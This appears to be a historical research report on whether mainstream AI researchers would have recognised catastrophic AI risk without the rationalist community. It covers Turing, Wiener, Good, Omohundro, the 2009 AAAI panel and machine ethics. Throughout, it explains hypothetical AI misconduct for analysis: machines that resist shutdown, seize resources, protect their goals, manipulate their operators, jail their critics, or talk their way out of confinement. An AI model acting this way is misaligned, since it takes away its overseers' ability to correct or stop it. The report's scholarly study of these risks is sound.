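# Would Mainstream AI Researchers Have Recognized Catastrophic Risk Without the Rationalist Community?

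## What the question asks and what would count as evidence

The rationalist community is a loose network of writers and readers that formed around the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the research institute he founded in 2000, and LessWrong, the web forum he started in 2009. Many of its members have long argued that advanced artificial intelligence carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For years few mainstream AI researchers took this idea seriously ("mainstream" here covers people who publish in the field's main conferences and journals and whose careers did not begin in AI safety). By 2023 some of the most eminent of them did, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems. This report addresses the counterfactual question of whether they and their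 colleagues would have come to take the risk seriously without the rationalist community, and if so, how much later.

Academic papers on AI safety tend to address the rationalist community's influence in a single sentence about where the field began. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says the field "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky." *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces its roots to the same two men but dates its real formation to the mid-2010s. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a staff biography from his own institute, MIRI, describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment who helped bring extinction risk to mainstream audiences. These accounts of the field's origins may be right, but they don't show whether a machine learning professor outside the field needed it in order to start worrying, since the first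 people to publish an idea may only be a few years ahead of others who would have reached it anyway.

### The community and its neighbors

Yudkowsky's organization, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Burden et al. (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* that it first set out to build advanced AI safely, for the enormous good such a system could do. Yudkowsky already expected that a self-improving machine could gain nearly absolute physical power, but he seems to have thought people could control it if they made it "Friendly," or broadly benevolent. At some later point, which Burden et al. cannot date exactly, the institute stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers. Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, therefore shifted his focus from building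 advanced AI to worrying about it before there was much of a community to persuade him.

The community formed later. Between 2006 and 2009 Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of blog posts on probability, cognitive bias and how to reason well, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong to host that kind of discussion. Some people came for reasons other than AI. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of the site's users said they had found it through his Harry Potter fan fiction. It is often unclear who belongs to the community, and its members argue about it.

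Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which ran from 2005 to 2024, was different. Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher best known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his institute was part of a faculty at Oxford. Its early work dealt largely with the ethics of human enhancement, and AI safety became a major focus only around 2010, according to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its first researchers. Its funding was also different. Sandberg attributes 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Oxford school endowed by the IT entrepreneur James Martin, 20% to a reinsurance company and 20% to private donors.

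Still, the two groups were always connected. Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of, started in 2006 as an outreach project of the Oxford institute, and Yudkowsky spoke at the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. An older link was the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to enhance human bodies and lifespans). Tom Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom and Sandberg both belonged to it. The group's mailing list, which dates from 1991, hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public, so it is hard to say that either man simply learned from the other.

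Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has a third origin. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill brought it together in Oxford, and one of its key early papers compared the cost-effectiveness of health programs in poor countries. Ord also worked at Bostrom's institute. According to Sandberg, the movement and the institute strongly influenced each other, with the movement taking up existential risk and the institute learning to choose research topics by asking where its work would make the most difference.

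Outsiders came to see these groups as one. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that they did merge into a single community, sustained by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about researchers worried about existential AI risk, who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. In this report, "the organized field" means the institutes, funders, university centers and company teams that worked on catastrophic AI risk before 2023, whether or not their members were rationalists. It includes Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which opened in 2012, but not a LessWrong reader who came for the essays on bias and never worked on AI. If the organized field changed a researcher's mind, the rationalists may deserve some of the credit,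 but how much is a separate question.

### The argument in two steps

The argument that all these people were passing around has two steps, misalignment and loss of control, and an example of Bostrom's shows both.

Suppose engineers instruct a very capable machine to make one million paperclips and then shut down, and the machine picks whichever plan gives the highest probability that a million paperclips exist. Once it has made them, that probability might be 99.99%, because a sensor could have failed or the count could be off. A recount might raise it to 99.999%, and a second counting station would raise it a little more. The objective gives no weight to electricity, steel or human life, so some further plan always scores slightly better than stopping, and the best-scoring plans turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. This is misalignment, a mismatch between the objective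 a system pursues and what people want from it. More intelligence would make the machine better at counting but wouldn't correct its objective, because in Bostrom's view a system's skill at reaching a goal is separate from what the goal is.

Loss of control enters when the operators notice and reach for the off switch. A machine without power counts nothing, so plans that keep the switch out of human hands score higher than plans that don't. The same holds for almost any other goal. Could the engineers fix this by giving shutdown a value of its own? Burden et al. explain why that is harder than it sounds:

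- If the value is too low, the best plan is to resist.
- If it is too high, the best plan is to behave so badly that the operators have to press the button.
- If it exactly balances, the best plan is a reckless gamble, with shutdown as the fallback whenever the gamble goes wrong.

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would quickly surpass human intelligence, which he called an "intelligence explosion." Such an explosion would make the danger sudden, but the two steps don't depend on it.

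They do depend on the machine behaving like a maximizer. Burden et al. point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously behave that way, and that nobody can say whether an advanced AI would. A skeptic can object on those grounds, but doubts about timing matter more for the history. The reasoning about goals requires no experiments, and a careful person could have worked it out decades ago. The belief that machines capable enough to be dangerous are coming *soon* needs evidence. A researcher can accept the whole paperclip argument and still not worry, because such machines look a century away. Two different things can therefore change a researcher's mind. One is hearing the argument about goals, which is the kind of contribution the rationalists made. The other is a capability shock, a sudden jump in what the researcher believes AI can do after seeing a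 system such as ChatGPT, and those shocks came from engineering.

### Noticing, concern and action

"Recognized" can refer to at least three levels of response. Noticing means stating that the risk is possible. Concern means believing that it matters now. Action means changing one's work or public stance because of it.

Noticing the risk is easy and did not require a rationalist community. The English writer Samuel Butler worried in 1863 that machines would outgrow humans and replace them as the dominant agents on the planet.

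Concern is rarer than noticing, and noticing doesn't reliably lead to it. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book, *Our Final Century*, about the ways civilization might end. He knew the claims about superhuman machines and an approaching "singularity," but he didn't think much of them at that point, and he placed their best-known proponents at the visionary fringe or beyond it.

Even people who are convinced of a risk can be slow to act on it. Sandberg writes that AI was one of the risks that most worried members of the Oxford institute for many years before it became a core part of their research. They were short of money and had to produce work that academic funders would recognize, and the institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers only in 2011 and 2012. If people who studied catastrophe for a living took that long, a professor with a laboratory to fund and no colleagues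 who shared the worry had much less reason to act. People often need practical support before they act on a concern, such as a salary, a conference that accepts the paper, or a few respectable people who have already gone first. The organized field provided a good deal of that support, so there is reason to expect that it influenced action most and had almost no effect on whether researchers noticed the risk. The answer could easily be "yes, at the same time" for one grade of recognition and "yes, but years later" for another.

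### Three worlds that people confuse

Arguments about the rationalists' influence often go wrong because the two sides have deleted different things from history.

The smallest counterfactual removes only Yudkowsky. Bostrom still writes, the Extropians still argue on their mailing list, and James Martin still donates to Oxford. Someone else might have gathered an online following around the same worries, perhaps later or less effectively. A larger counterfactual removes the whole rationalist community, including the Singularity Institute, LessWrong, and the readers who went on to become researchers, organizers and donors. Bostrom's institute and effective altruism still exist, but with fewer allies and recruits. The question in the title refers to this case. The largest counterfactual also removes Bostrom, and with him the Oxford institute and *Superintelligence*. That leaves the older literature,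 science fiction, and whatever AI researchers would have worked out for themselves.

These are easy to confuse. Even if Bostrom could have managed without Yudkowsky, we can't infer from that what would have happened without both of them. And if a famous researcher got the argument from Bostrom's book, that is evidence of LessWrong's influence only if the rationalists influenced the book.

Without the rationalists, AI itself might also have developed differently. An opinion piece in Salon (2024) argued that the loudest "doomers" bear a disproportionate share of the responsibility for starting and sustaining the race to build advanced AI, and that they have sped it up more than the people who openly want it to go faster. Its first example is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who helps fund both the rationalists and the effective altruists. The author is a fierce critic and the charge is hard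 to prove, but the circles did overlap. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded the AI company DeepMind, presented at the Oxford institute's conference in January 2011. If the Salon piece is even partly right, ChatGPT would have arrived later without the rationalists, and any researchers alarmed by a sudden jump in AI capability would have been alarmed later too. They might then have recognized the risk, say, three years later but at the same level of AI capability. "How much later?" therefore needs two answers, one in years and one in terms of how capable AI had become by the time people worried.

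### Four tests for a change of mind

Nobody can rerun history, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. Four questions about each person can help, though the answers can be misleading: whether they had encountered the argument and from whom (exposure), what came before their change of mind (timing), what they say about it, and who else was making the argument (substitutes).

Exposure is harder to establish than publication dates and conference programs suggest, because an argument can influence people who never had direct contact with its source. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* imagines a computer science student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, follows the forums, and then takes a job building language models at a tech company. A senior researcher there could learn the whole argument from that student without ever visiting LessWrong. Proving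 that someone was not exposed is harder still, partly because some of the record is closed. The Extropians' discussions from before 1998, for example, were private by agreement among the subscribers. Exposure also doesn't prove influence, since many people encountered the argument, thought it silly, and didn't change their work.

Timing helps to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of a new AI system, but it can hide the argument's contribution. If a researcher ignored books about AI risk for a decade and then changed position weeks after trying a new system, the system looks like the cause, even though both may have been necessary. Someone who has never heard of misalignment may respond to a startling chatbot by worrying about jobs or propaganda, while someone who read about paperclips nine years earlier already has another way to interpret it. Sometimes the argument and the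 technical progress also arrive too close together for timing to separate their effects. *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, in the middle of the deep learning boom, and Burden et al. credit the two together with drawing talent and money into the field.

A person's own account is often the best evidence available and can settle points that dates can't, but it is a memory, usually recorded years later. Ough found that two decades on, the people involved were hazy about how Bostrom had won James Martin's support, and fell back on a story about a lucky seat at a donors' dinner. A gradual change of opinion must be harder to reconstruct than the founding of an institute. Mainstream scientists also have some reason to play down a debt to rationalism, because scholars have criticized AI safety's ties to it as a source of ideological sameness. Insiders have reason to play the debt up. On LessWrong,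 evalu, in *evalu's Shortform*, credits Yudkowsky and other early figures with "a huge counterfactual impact." One reply advises discounting such intuitions about any community one belongs to, since many subcultures think of themselves this way, which seems fair. But evalu also says that without the rationalists, AI safety "is still picked up," only with worse thinking. So even an admirer credits the community with improving the response, and more or less takes the worry itself for granted.

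Finally, removing one voice changes less if there were substitutes, meaning others who were making the same case at the same time. But independence is very hard to prove once an idea is in circulation, because two people who say the same thing may have reached it separately or picked it up from the same source. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of the idea up to 1993, includes an example from 1966. That year the novelist Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*, in which superpowers race to build thinking computers and one machine takes control of the planet, and a writer named Cade argued in earnest that rivalry between nations would end in rule by machine. They may have reached the idea separately, or both may have been responding to the same Cold War mood. Muehlhauser finds that, in general, these ideas developed "as they passed from mind to mind" over many decades,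 rather than coming from a few great men. This counts against treating Yudkowsky as indispensable, but it also means that by the 2010s hardly anyone in computing could claim to have reached the idea wholly alone. A substitute also has to be heard. A warning that sat unread in a journal for forty years is evidence that someone could think of the risk, but it tells us very little about whether AI researchers would have listened.

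The most useful evidence is what people wrote at the time. A dated statement of concern from before any known contact with the organized field is strong evidence that the writer reached the concern independently. If a statement from the time names its source, and no surprising new AI system had just appeared, it is strong evidence that the source influenced the writer. Recollections in later interviews are noticeably weaker evidence than either.

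## Warnings from computer scientists before 2010

Computer scientists warned about AI several times before 2010, and the earliest warnings came before Yudkowsky was born. In May 1951 the BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a lecture by Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out much of the theory behind the digital computer (Turing, 1951). Turing mainly wanted to show that it was reasonable to call such machines brains, but he added that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought the species should "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

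Turing was blunter in another radio talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). It described how machines might learn and improve, and concluded that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. He gave the talk on a discussion program whose regular panel included a professor of mathematics and a philosopher, so the idea had an educated audience from the start. Turing didn't explain why control by machines would go badly for people. He inferred the takeover from the machines' superior ability alone, without arguing that their goals would conflict with ours.

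Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, warned about misalignment in a *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers didn't put in. If that were true, people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His counterexample was a checkers program that gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as lost pieces and mobility, and chose the move with the highest score. It also reviewed past games and shifted the weights toward those that went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

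Wiener also argued that although people might in principle understand a machine like this, they might do so only long after it had finished its task. An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because the operator has to know when to use it, and a machine much faster than its operator may do irrevocable damage before the operator has the necessary information. He compared the operator to a patient who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because his nerves don't carry signals about where his legs are.

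Norbert Wiener warned that a machine's speed is dangerous when its purpose is badly stated. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned nuclear strategy from war games could win on points while sacrificing the country, if the scoring rules left out what the country's people cared about. Wiener wrote that people who use such machines "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they put in is the one they really desire.

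Wiener's bottle factory closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip machine, which came decades later. Unlike Bostrom's machine, the factory doesn't resist being shut down, but its owner discovers the problem too late. Wiener came closer to the idea of resistance in a passage on slavery, where he argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence are incompatible, since a clever slave could end up controlling his master. He thought that as machines became more capable, they would come closer to the dominance Samuel Butler had foreseen.

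In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, predicted an intelligence explosion that would end in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though other writers usually date it to 1965), grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. One of the talks was at the artificial intelligence sessions of an engineering conference, so people in the field heard his ideas directly. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, including the design of machines. Such a machine would be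 the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yet the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. Like Yudkowsky in 2000, Good expected the technology to be enormously powerful and wanted it built soon.

By 1970 Good had thought harder about how to control such a machine. Muehlhauser quotes an article from that year in which Good explains why cutting the power might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and pick older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned. Good therefore thought people should watch the machine's "motivation," as they do with politicians. He conceded that the chance of such a machine arriving soon might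 be small, but he thought the consequences were so large that somebody should start an association to consider them. He hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

Almost nobody seems to have noticed the discussion of superintelligent machines in I. J. Good's 1970 article. A 2012 paper from the Singularity Institute may have been the first to cite the article for that discussion.

### Minsky's example and Omohundro's drives

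Good described how a machine might protect itself, but he did not explain why a machine with an ordinary goal would do so. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example that partly answers this question. Suppose engineers build a program to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproven conjecture about prime numbers. Although the goal is purely mathematical, the program might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers, because more computing power would improve its chances of success.

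It is hard to say when Minsky came up with this idea. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* reproduces the account in Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, where they write only that he "once suggested" it. Because the remark is undated, it can't show that he had the idea before the rationalists did. But Muehlhauser lists an afterword that Minsky wrote in 1984 among the early works on machines whose rules have unintended consequences, so Minsky had at least been thinking about related problems for a long time.

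The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned examples like Minsky's into a general argument in "The Basic AI Drives," a 2008 conference paper. A capable program whose only goal is to win at chess would, like the paperclip machine, do better by preventing its own shutdown. It would also do better by acquiring hardware, which would make it play more strongly, and by blocking changes to its goal, since a version with some other goal would win less chess. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and expected them in almost any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took care to counteract them. Wiener and Good had lacked this general argument, under which the danger doesn't depend on an unusual goal or on anything like malice.

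Omohundro had a conventional research career in physics and computer science, and his argument rests on the standard economic theory of rational choice, so he could have developed it without the Singularity Institute's help. But he spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2007, and in the paper he thanks Yudkowsky, among many others, for discussing the ideas with him. His paper is therefore not a clear case of independent discovery. The contact may not have changed his argument, but it suggests that by 2008 the institute was one of the few places where a computer scientist with this worry could find people to discuss it with.

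### Why no research program followed

The most obvious reason few people changed careers to restrain AI is that the machines were weak. Wiener himself expected the brain to outperform machines at some level for a long time. Nearly fifty years later, robots still could not really see or hear, according to *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides by the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Selman recalls that researchers developed their methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply perception, but nothing did. He says that even Stanley, a celebrated self-driving car from 2005, drove "blind."

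Funding cuts also discouraged warnings. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again around the end of the 1980s, both times after researchers had promised much more than they delivered. A scientist who warned about superhuman machines in 1990 would have sounded much like the people whose promises had just embarrassed the field.

It was also nobody's job to study the problem. A computer science department had no reason to hire someone to study machines that didn't exist. Thirty years after Good asked for an association, the closest thing to one was Yudkowsky's institute, which at first was trying to build such a machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but he argued for continuing to develop them because only a large and capable civilization could survive the plagues and asteroids that would come sooner or later. The computer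 scientist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, and argued that over the years such a prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would set him free. Vinge was also a novelist, and his ideas spread partly through science fiction.

But weak machines can't fully explain why earlier computer scientists didn't organize, because AI was still weak when the rationalists did. When Yudkowsky's institute and LessWrong began, nothing like ChatGPT existed, yet a small group took the argument seriously, raised money and recruited people. No group of computer scientists did this in the half century after Turing's broadcasts, which is probably the best evidence in the early history that the rationalists added something. The internet may explain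 part of the difference, since it gave the Extropians and LessWrong readers an easy way to find each other that the few scattered people worried about AI in 1970 lacked.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The field officially took up the question in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set up a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, and he chaired the panel with Selman. The 25 members listed by AAAI were leading researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Margaret Boden, and none came from the Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss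 the risks of recombinant DNA.

The panel was largely a reaction to outside writers, though apparently not to the rationalists in particular. Horvitz told the New York Times that the field would have to make some sort of statement sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people very concerned about intelligent machines (*Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, 2009). He also compared their ideas to the Rapture. AAAI's charge to the panel cites Good and Vinge, along with popular movies and Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), singles out Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected a mostly wonderful "singularity," and mentions his book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. It doesn't mention Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute. The institute may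 have added to the public discussion, since Kurzweil had helped it launch the Singularity Summit in 2006, but Kurzweil, Vinge and popular movies would probably have prompted the panel without it.

One of the panel's three subgroups studied the pace of AI progress and the control of AI. Its members read earlier work on the intelligence explosion, and the panel as a whole was skeptical of an explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable, and shifting attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges." Other members worked on those challenges and recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on smooth transfers of control between people and machines. They also worried that criminals or hostile governments would build AI into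 malware, and they wanted defensive research to start before anyone had seen such an attack.

The panel's members agreed that more research on verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted technical work to define an "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate how likely it was. The panel had no budget or staff to start such a research program.

David McAllester, a machine learning researcher who chaired the subgroup on control, which examined the intelligence explosion, did not share the overall skepticism. In a conversation that summer, which the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), McAllester predicted an "AI Chain Reaction," in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the process repeats. He thought the singularity would definitely happen and could come within a couple of decades.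 Fortnow doesn't report him calling it dangerous, however, so McAllester is a poor example of a researcher who recognized catastrophic risk early.

Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, said the meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived very optimistic and convinced that the predictions of Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a software entrepreneur who feared the new technology, were far off. He left wanting to speak out, in particular about the vast amounts of personal data that companies and others were collecting. A few months of serious reflection on the future of AI could therefore make an eminent researcher more worried, though in his case mainly about privacy.

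Little followed from the panel for several years. Horvitz and Selman had described their report as a summary ahead of a final version, but it was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a book on the singularity reprinted it three years later (Horvitz and Selman 2012). The main institutional result came in 2014, when Stanford University agreed to host a One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, with a new report every five years. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) traces the study back to the panel and lists 18 possible topics, including the loss of control of AI systems. He asks what research could help people understand a dangerous superintelligence, but he also says that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted," and he thought the harm from delaying useful AI would probably outweigh the concerns some people had voiced.

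Selman's slides, which describe opinion about five years after the panel, show a larger change. He writes that in 2009 members saw no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally started to work after more than fifty years. He also mentions deep learning and unprecedented commercial investment, but he doesn't credit any book or argument. This supports the view that capability drives concern, at least as one well-placed insider remembered it. But when Selman turns to what researchers should do, he proposes "Friendly AI by design" and credits the idea to Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term, so the rationalists' vocabulary was already in circulation by then.

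### Is the argument hard to discover?

Yudkowsky and a former colleague have made claims that seem to support opposite conclusions. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin," a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that to be his peer, someone would have to be able to write the list unprompted, not just read it and agree. He claimed to have done this with the "null string" as input, meaning that nobody had argued him into it, and he complained that nobody else had produced such a document. If he is right, the world could have been much worse off without him.

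Andrew Critch, who left MIRI around 2017 to return to academia, has argued that the case for AI risk is very simple: things that are smarter than people can outsmart them and cause them trouble. He was disputing the idea that only a small, select group can understand the danger, though he was replying to someone else and not to "AGI Ruin." He cited years of informal conversations with Uber drivers, people at public events and academics from various fields, who in his experience followed the argument easily.

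Both claims could be true, because recognizing an argument is much easier than inventing it. Critch, who had worked at MIRI, was the one who brought up extinction with his drivers. His experience suggests that somebody had to spread the argument, but it doesn't show that this person had to be a rationalist, or that anyone else would have volunteered.

The early history counts against the strong version of Yudkowsky's claim. Between 1959 and 1970, Good wrote about the intelligence explosion, the possibility of extermination, the need to give machines the right aims, and the weakness of the off switch, and he proposed organized work on the problem. Wiener warned about giving a machine a misstated purpose. They mainly lacked Omohundro's explanation of why a harmless goal leads to self-protection, and Minsky's example contains a good part of that. No single person wrote down everything in "AGI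 Ruin," much of which concerns the difficulties of training modern systems, but a professor doesn't need all of it to start worrying. Yudkowsky may not have reached his views entirely alone either. By some accounts, he came to see the importance of an AI's goals only after arguing online with Bostrom and others.

His defenders can reasonably reply that thousands of people worked in computing between 1951 and 2000, and only a handful wrote anything like this. Scientists could have discussed these ideas widely in the 1960s, but they did not. The years of silence around Good's 1970 article support this reply, and a post on Fortnow's blog is another small piece of evidence. Fortnow introduced McAllester's chain reaction by mentioning the Times article on the dangers of overly smart computers, then rejected the idea because he believed that people think in ways computers never can. His readers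 left 25 comments. One compared him to the chemists who thought that nobody could ever synthesize organic compounds in a laboratory, and others debated Turing machines and the speed of neurons. Though well able to follow the argument, the commenters were more interested in a different question, and none discussed whether a self-improving computer would be dangerous.

The AAAI panel counts against Critch's argument. Its members were leading academics and industry researchers who spent months on the subject and read the relevant literature. They seem to have understood the idea and judged it improbable. The short version of the argument invites objections that may never come up in a friendly conversation in a taxi: that superhuman AI is centuries away, that it may be impossible, or that software can't do much in the physical world. AI researchers knew these objections best, and the state of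 the technology in 2009 made the one about timing look strong. Quick agreement from a stranger is also weak evidence of concern, since people will agree with many alarming ideas and then carry on as before.

The count of early discoverers is also biased, because it covers the decades when machines were weakest and researchers had the least reason to think about their dangers. It can't show how many people would have reached the argument unprompted if they had seen GPT-4. Later evidence can't clearly show this either, because by 2010 the standard AI textbook, used at more than a thousand universities, discussed Good, Minsky, Omohundro and Yudkowsky within a few pages of each other.

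## Academic ethicists and philosophers

Moral philosophers had less reason than engineers to wait for capable machines before considering the risk. Ethicists have long asked whether a very intelligent agent would also be good, and anyone could have asked this about computers in 1970. Ethics seems the most likely academic field to have raised the alarm without the rationalists.

The best-known early moral critic of AI was a computer scientist, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists wanted to use such programs on patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should keep certain decisions for themselves, such as a judge's or a therapist's, however intelligent computers become.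 He also drew on Wiener's warning about machines that outrun their operators in a chapter on programs so large that nobody understands them any more.

The rationalist community didn't exist in 1976, so Weizenbaum's concern was independent of it. His concern came close to loss of control, but it was about institutions using computers to avoid responsibility, as he believed the Pentagon had done during the Vietnam War. He didn't argue that a machine would resist its operators. His colleagues' reaction was also discouraging. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence," reviewed the book and called it moralistic and incoherent.

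### Machine ethics in the 2000s

Thirty years later, a few philosophers and computer scientists started a field called machine ethics. They wanted to build machines that make acceptable moral decisions on their own, which differs from telling people how to use machines. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson helped organize the field's first international symposium in 2005, according to the author note in their article *Robot Be Good*.

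Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, discussed whether a computer could calculate what is right. They started with a simple form of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. For each person an act affects, the machine multiplies the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (on a scale from 2 to −2) by its duration and its probability, and then adds up the results:

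total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The philosopher on the Andersons' team took up machine ethics to improve ethics with the help of machines, and fear of the machines seems to have had little to do with it. The Andersons had considered a machine that adds up the pleasure and displeasure each act would cause, weighted by strength, duration and probability, and picks the act with the highest total. They worried that this sum could override people's rights, so they preferred a list of several duties, but moral theory had no rule for cases where the duties conflict. They write in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that the chance to solve this problem was a major reason she entered the field.

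The Andersons did consider loss of control. They imagined a machine that behaves well at first and later begins to favor itself. They replied that evolution may have made people selfish, and that engineers could build machines without that selfishness, perhaps even machines that behave better than people do. Omohundro's paper on AI drives, published the next year, weakens this reply because the chess program it describes would resist shutdown without being selfish. The Andersons cited the HAL 9000 computer, *The Matrix* and Bill Joy for the fear itself, much the same popular material that prompted the AAAI panel.

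Their 2011 anthology, also called *Machine Ethics*, dealt mostly with machines of modest ability. In the introduction they discuss a cash dispenser and a robot that lectures a woman about taking her pills and says "You don't love me anymore" when she sends it away. One contributor, J. Storrs Hall, thought that computers would eventually do anything a person can and might become more intelligent than people. He concluded that people had better teach computers their responsibilities well.

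James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the field its standard vocabulary by dividing machines into four kinds:

- Ethical impact agents affect people for good or ill, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have safety built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount.
- Explicit ethical agents can apply moral principles to new situations and resolve conflicts between them.
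- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do.

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, advised researchers to aim for explicit agents, because full agents were unlikely "in the foreseeable future, if at all." He came close to the idea of misalignment in discussing Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not let a human come to harm. A robot that took this literally might roam the world preventing harm, or keep blocking its owner's plans because nearly every plan carries some risk. Moor concluded that Asimov's laws were inadequate but did not pursue the problem further. He listed five references: a book by Asimov, a paper by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and three of his own articles. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a 2009 version for a general audience, adds a remark about drones and battle robots operating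 near civilians but does not mention superhuman machines.

Bostrom's paperclip machine doesn't clearly fit anywhere in Moor's scheme, because it is far more capable than people but needs neither consciousness nor free will. Moor left the most advanced machines aside because he doubted that machines would become persons, but a machine like Bostrom's could be dangerous without being a person.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher at Indiana University, came closest to addressing catastrophic risk, though at first they dismissed it. *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), which they wrote with Smit, denied that advanced robots would "enslave or exterminate us" and called some of the fears about AI farfetched. "We're not futurists," they wrote. They wanted experts to reassure the public, as members of the AAAI panel would three years later. But they also observed that hundreds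 of engineers contribute to a modern system, that no single person may understand how its parts will interact, and that its makers often can't predict what it will do in a new situation. Wiener and Weizenbaum had drawn alarming conclusions from similar facts, but Allen and his colleagues concluded that machines would need moral judgment of their own.

Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2008) discusses superhuman machines in part of its last chapter. In a talk that December, printed later, Wallach (2010) said the opening part of the chapter was about the singularity and the challenge of keeping machines friendly when their intelligence equals or exceeds that of humans. He also listed "friendly AI" among the names for his own field. The passages he read aloud name Kurzweil and Moravec as the scientists predicting such machines. He and Allen complained that there were very few articles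 on building moral machines compared with the amount written about speculative futures.

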